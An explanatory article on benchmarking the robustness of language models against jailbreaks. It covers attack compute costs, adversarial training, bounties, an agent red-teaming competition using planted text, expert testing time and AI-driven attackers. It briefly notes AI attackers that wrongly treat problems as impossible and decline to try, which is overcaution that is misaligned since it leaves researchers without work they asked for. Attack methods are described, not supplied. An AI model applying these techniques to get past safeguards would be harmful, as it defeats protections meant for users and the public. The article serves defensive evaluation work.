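Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after the first stage of training. Between the first stage and the last, the cost of the template attack fell by half and its success rate after ten attempts rose from 50% to 90%. A developer who tested only an early version would have overestimated the robustness of the finished model.

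Increasing the size of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters made the gradient attack 20 times as expensive, but the template attack only 2.8 times. Part of the increase would occur even if the attacker needed no more attempts, because a bigger model costs more to run. The gradient attack's success rate did fall from 99% to 73%, but the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%.

The extra safety training for Qwen3 increased the computation needed for the two attacks that use ordinary language but reduced it for the gradient attack. The amount also varied by subject, with the template attack needing about five times as much computation for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. An average over all subjects would therefore mislead readers about how much computation a cybercriminal needs.

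Attackers can also save computation by tuning the attack on a smaller model. Gradient attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues tuned on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded 15% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The success rate then levelled off, even with more computation on the small model.

"Not reached" is weak evidence of robustness in these tests, because they stopped GCG after ten steps and it normally runs for 500. The researchers also acknowledge that they used no attacks designed for a particular defence, and that their automated judge makes mistakes.

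*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes another weakness of counting computation. A jailbreak copied from the internet takes no computation to find, and some published attacks start from text that somebody else has already tuned. The count may be correct for the person who copies the text but leave out the work that went into discovering it.

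### When attacker and defender both spend more

A defender can try to increase the compute an attack needs by using more compute in training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured whether attackers or defenders benefit more from extra compute. They worked mainly with models that classify text, for example as spam or not, because it is easy to tell whether an attack on them has worked. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

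Each round of adversarial training added 200 newly attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But the success rate rose smoothly again as the attacker spent more.

The relationship between the two budgets can be written as

A = k × Dˢ

where D is the computation spent on adversarial training, A is the computation the attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate, and k and s are constants. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A. If s is 0.5, the defender must spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs. Howe and colleagues plotted this for spam detection at a success rate of 2% and found s below 1 at every model size. If both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

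Larger models were more favourable to the defender, because the computation needed to attack them grew faster than the computation needed to train them. If this continues, attacks on very large models will eventually need more computation than the training that resists them. This is an extrapolation from fairly small models and one type of defence. Models of every size were also trained only against text added at the end of the prompt, and they failed to resist when the attacker put the tuned text before it.

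The value of s doesn't account for how often each side has to repeat its computation. In one of the spam tests, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used as much computation as ten such attacks reduced the success rate to under 10%. The defender does this training once, but an attacker who tunes the text separately for each email has to run a new search every time. A universal jailbreak removes the defender's advantage, because the attacker also runs the search only once.

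### Does a high price amount to security?

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on needing too much computation to break, as encryption does, but they don't extend this to a defence that takes "a few days of GPU time" to break. If a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours, they don't consider it secure in the cryptographic sense. At a million billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit encryption key would take about ten million billion years. By contrast, an attack that takes three days on one processor takes about 45 minutes on a hundred, if the work divides evenly.

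Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should instead aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, even if some would still succeed, because real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on their money. Irregular makes a similar argument about criminals who try many targets and need only occasional success.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities, Meta and Norton point to abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms. They call for precise threat models that include the attacker's costs. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their finding of no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients.

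This supports the view that attackers care about cost, but it doesn't show that expensive attacks are harmless. Attackers may use simple tactics because those still work, and may switch to more expensive ones once defenders block the simple ones. An attacker without gradients can also run much the same search less efficiently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. Apruzzese and colleagues also gathered their evidence before AI agents could write and run attacks. These agents have reduced the skill a complicated attack requires.

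Their evidence does give testers a reason to include low-compute attacks as well as sophisticated ones, because an attacker needs only enough compute for the least demanding attack that works. If a benchmark ran only the gradient attack, which takes 400 TFLOPs, the larger Qwen2.5 model would look well protected, but an attacker with templates needs only 23 TFLOPs.

FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails against Claude Fable 5 can move to a model with weaker safeguards. For knowledge that several models share, the relevant price is the lowest price of extracting it from any of them. A developer can still protect abilities that only its own model has.

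Whether a price is high enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A fraudster who makes $100 from each successful scam won't pay $224 for each one. Someone planning an attack with a chemical weapon might readily pay $14,000, and could share the jailbreak with others afterwards. Making attacks more expensive is therefore a sensible aim for fraud and spam. But a price that an individual can afford offers little protection by itself against weapons attacks, so Nasr and colleagues' stricter standard is better there.

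Money is not the attacker's only constraint. Irregular excludes cases where a failed attempt alerts the defender or closes off the route, because the attacker then has only a few chances. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

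An attacker who can open new accounts will need about six on average, so the price of the attack includes the cost of those accounts. If the developer can reliably recognise a returning attacker, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding, however much they spend.

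## How can a benchmark include skilled and persistent attackers?

On the AI Security Leaderboard, combinations of techniques that an experienced red-teamer picked were far more likely to work than random ones. A benchmark that runs only automated attacks may therefore miss much of what a skilled person would find.

One way to recruit skilled and persistent attackers is to offer a bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes that bounty's successor. Anthropic also opened a defended model to the public for a week. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an open competition that the security company Gray Swan held. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs its own testers and published some of their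 results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Test | Attackers | Access | Pay | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 183 active | Chat, with some feedback on results | Up to $15,000 a report, $95,000 in all | About 4,720 hours over two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demo | 339 who passed at least one question | Chat, with automatic grading | $55,000 in all | About 3,700 hours over seven days | One universal jailbreak |
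| 2026 bounty, final system | Not reported | Direct programming access to the model | Up to $35,000 | About 1,736 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Open competition | Nearly 2,000 | Anonymous agents with simulated tools | $171,800 in prizes | About a month | Over 62,000 successful attacks |
| AISI, two models | Expert staff | Partnership with the developers | Salaries | 10 minutes and over 7 hours | A universal jailbreak of each |

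### Bounties

Anthropic's bounties tested *constitutional classifiers*, filters that monitor a conversation and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

For the first bounty, the company invited 405 of 800 applicants and told them how the defence was built. They had to find one method to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader accepted an answer if it scored at least half as many points for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions.

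Nine reports passed on more than six questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions. By that standard, all nine would count. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had exploited weaknesses in the grader. When they required answers to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report passed on more than five questions.

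The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, but the bounty participants had not attacked that version.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of this work, reports the results of the public demo, which used eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The demo involved no more total effort than the first bounty, though the subject, questions and feedback were different. Anthropic points out that the grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic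 also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have patched them.

The 2026 paper compares four versions of the defence. A jailbreak counts as "serious" if it succeeded on more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it succeeded on all eight.

| Defence | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
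| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the final system the most robust because it had the fewest serious jailbreaks per attempt. It also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a great improvement on the prototype. But the numbers of successes are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If successes occur independently at a steady rate, and λ is the number expected, then

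chance of no successes = e^(−λ)

chance of one success or none = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

At the third system's rate of serious jailbreaks, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the first system's rate of universal jailbreaks, they would produce 1.1 on average, with a 32% chance of none. The final system may well be better, but this test could easily have given the same result if it were no better.

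Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks of the third system in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Open competitions

An open competition can attract many more people. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several AI companies. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated settings, either by chatting with an agent or by planting text in material it would read. In each setting, the attacker had to make the agent break rules such as keeping other people's data private. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts.

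Every model failed repeatedly, and in every setting. Attacks through planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct chat. Overall, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions, but in only about 3.4% of the 1.8 million individual attempts. A benchmark has to specify whether it counts sessions or attempts, since one session can contain many attempts.

The competition was better at finding many weaknesses than at measuring how hard the worst ones are to find. It gave prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being first to break a model, which encouraged people to look for easy successes. Breaking one rule in one setting is also much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. The organisers paid less than $3 in prize money per successful attack, but this leaves out the attackers' unpaid time.

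### Expert hours

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The second took over seven hours, and the testers had to develop a new attack.

These are single measurements, and luck affects how soon a search succeeds. If an expert's chance of succeeding in the next minute stays the same however long the search has lasted, an observed time of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 136 hours. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the difference between the models. If both were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time.

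Xander Davies of AISI, in a talk on this work, calls the time needed to break a model a rough metric. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. AISI attributes the improvement in robustness mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards, since general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' robustness in the Gray Swan competition data.

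The amount an expert can achieve in an hour also changes over time. AISI's testers learn from each model they break and build better tools, so seven hours of their work in 2025 probably achieved more than seven hours a year earlier. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, an attack can take few human hours but a lot of computation, so testers need to report both.

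The experts have kept succeeding in later tests, at least in some areas. In 2026, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Hours from a bounty mean something different from AISI's hours. The person who found the one serious jailbreak of Anthropic's final system reported spending 30 hours on it. All the participants together spent about 1,736 hours for that one success, nearly 60 times as long. If an attacker is about as skilled as the average participant and can't tell in advance whether a search will succeed, the total is a better guide to the expected effort, because the 30 hours cover only the search that succeeded.

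### AI systems as attackers

Skilled people are expensive and hard to recruit, so testers would like AI systems to do more of the work. This includes writing adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had thought could not be automated.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Some of the defences were written as teaching exercises, and others come from real research. Security researchers already do this work, so a model that did it well would be immediately useful to them.

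The researchers' agent broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. A tester who chose between the two by their results on the exercises would therefore have picked the one that was worse at breaking real defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on real defences to the greater difficulty of attacking real code.

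Those scores date from March 2025 and greatly understate what agents can do now. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released in July 2026, also includes easier and full-strength schemes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the five models tested broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength ones.

AI attackers can also make far more attempts than people can. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* covers hundreds of thousands of attempts at 7,826 harmful requests, with three models voting on whether each apparent success was real. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the target's answers, while fixed ways of disguising a request rarely worked.

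### Two years of review and a 60-hour attack

Cryptographers have long relied on public review to find weaknesses before anyone uses a new scheme. HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Paganini (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* that an AI model found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed.

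Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and found a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work needed to break a scheme. Halving 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack put no systems at risk.

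In two years of review, people had not found this attack on HAWK with the methods they had, but that could not show what a new kind of attacker would find. Most defences for AI models have had far less scrutiny than HAWK. The $100,000 search cost slightly more than Anthropic paid out in its entire first bounty and nearly three times its largest later prize, so a bounty may not attract an effort on this scale.

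Expert review still has value. In the same project, the model found a much faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but only on a weakened version with fewer rounds of scrambling. The full cipher has withstood decades of attempts by people with strong reasons to break it. A long run of failed attacks is much better evidence of security when many capable attackers have kept trying and used new tools as they appeared.

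AI attackers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target. Willison (2026) quotes instructions from the project in which the researcher complains that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and don't try. A tester who accepted the first refusal would have recorded a failed attack. Before counting a failed attack as evidence of security, testers should check how much work the agent did and whether it can break a target with a known weakness.

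Checking a successful attack can take longer than finding it. According to The Hacker News, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of Anthropic's two results was correct.

### What it means when nobody succeeds

A bounty reveals an existing jailbreak only if someone capable takes part, finds it and reports it. If those steps have probabilities q, s and d, each given that the earlier steps have happened, then

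chance that the test reveals the jailbreak = q × s × d

Suppose a capable attacker has a 50% chance of taking part, a 40% chance of then succeeding and an 80% chance of reporting a success. The test then has only a 16% chance of revealing a jailbreak that exists. Someone who was 80% sure before the test that a jailbreak existed should still be about 77% sure if nobody reports one. If all three probabilities were 90%, the lack of reports would lower that belief to about 52%.

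Small prizes make experts less likely to take part. Consider a consultant who earns $150 an hour and expects to need 100 hours, the time it took to find the one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's second system. That time is worth $15,000. A $35,000 prize justifies the work financially only if the consultant has at least a 43% chance of winning, and a $15,000 prize does so only if winning is certain. Some people take part for interest or reputation, but test designers can't assume that the best attackers will. AISI avoids this problem by paying its testers whether or not they succeed.

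Dividing the work among many people can also hide a weakness. The first bounty's 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, for a total of 4,720 hours. If an attack takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours will never find it. Organisers should publish how long the most persistent participants worked as well as the total.

Rules on access have a similar effect. Anthropic currently offers free access to the defended model and up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but only for biological questions it supplies. A lack of winners would therefore be little evidence of robustness on other subjects. Rules can also make attacks easier than in real life, as instant grading did in the public demo, and if attackers still fail, the result is more convincing.

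Some organisers leave out successes that would be useful to a real attacker. One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let a short piece of an answer through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably excluded this from their assessment of the classifier, but it should count as a failure in a test of the whole system's security.

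A model with no known universal jailbreak may still have narrower ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and knew of no universal jailbreak at the end of that month. But Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government responded by imposing export controls on 12 June, and that the company then suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. When Anthropic investigated, it found that weaker models could produce the same results, so the bypass had given attackers little new.

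The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to grade a partial jailbreak. Anthropic has developed a draft scale with other companies that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. The total gives a severity from 0 to 4. A benchmark could use such a scale to report the worst jailbreak found, which would be more informative than a yes or no. Someone other than the developer should do the scoring, since a developer has an interest in low scores.

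When attackers fail to break a new defence, the best way to interpret the result is to test the same attackers on a defence with a known weakness. If they break that one quickly, their failure is evidence that the new defence is harder to break. If they break neither, the test was probably too weak. Anthropic's first system partly served this purpose because participants broke it, but the later tests used different questions and prizes and may have attracted different people.

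### Repeating a test that depends on people

Human attackers remember what worked last time, so researchers can't repeat a test with them under the same conditions. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition added o3 late, after participants had already practised on the other models, and they warn that this may have made o3 look more vulnerable than it was.

One remedy is to save the successful attacks. The organisers chose 4,700 of them for the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a plan to keep the leaderboard private and add attacks from future competitions, without which ART would become another static test set.

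OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and with its latest automated attackers. The old jailbreaks show whether known weaknesses have returned, and the new attackers may find weaknesses that OpenAI has not yet patched. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An AI attacker makes it easier to repeat a test exactly. A tester can keep the attacking model, its instructions and its budget fixed, and run it against every new defence. This keeps scores comparable from year to year, but the attacker falls behind what real attackers use. An outdated attacker can miss every weakness, as Kurakin and colleagues' tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed. A benchmark therefore also needs results from the newest attacker, including results against some older defences.

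In tests with human attackers, organisers can compare an old and a new defence at the same time by randomly assigning participants to one or the other without telling them which. Both groups would get the same questions, prizes and time limit. Differences in skill would then tend to balance out, and results on the old defence would show whether this year's attackers were skilled enough to break anything.
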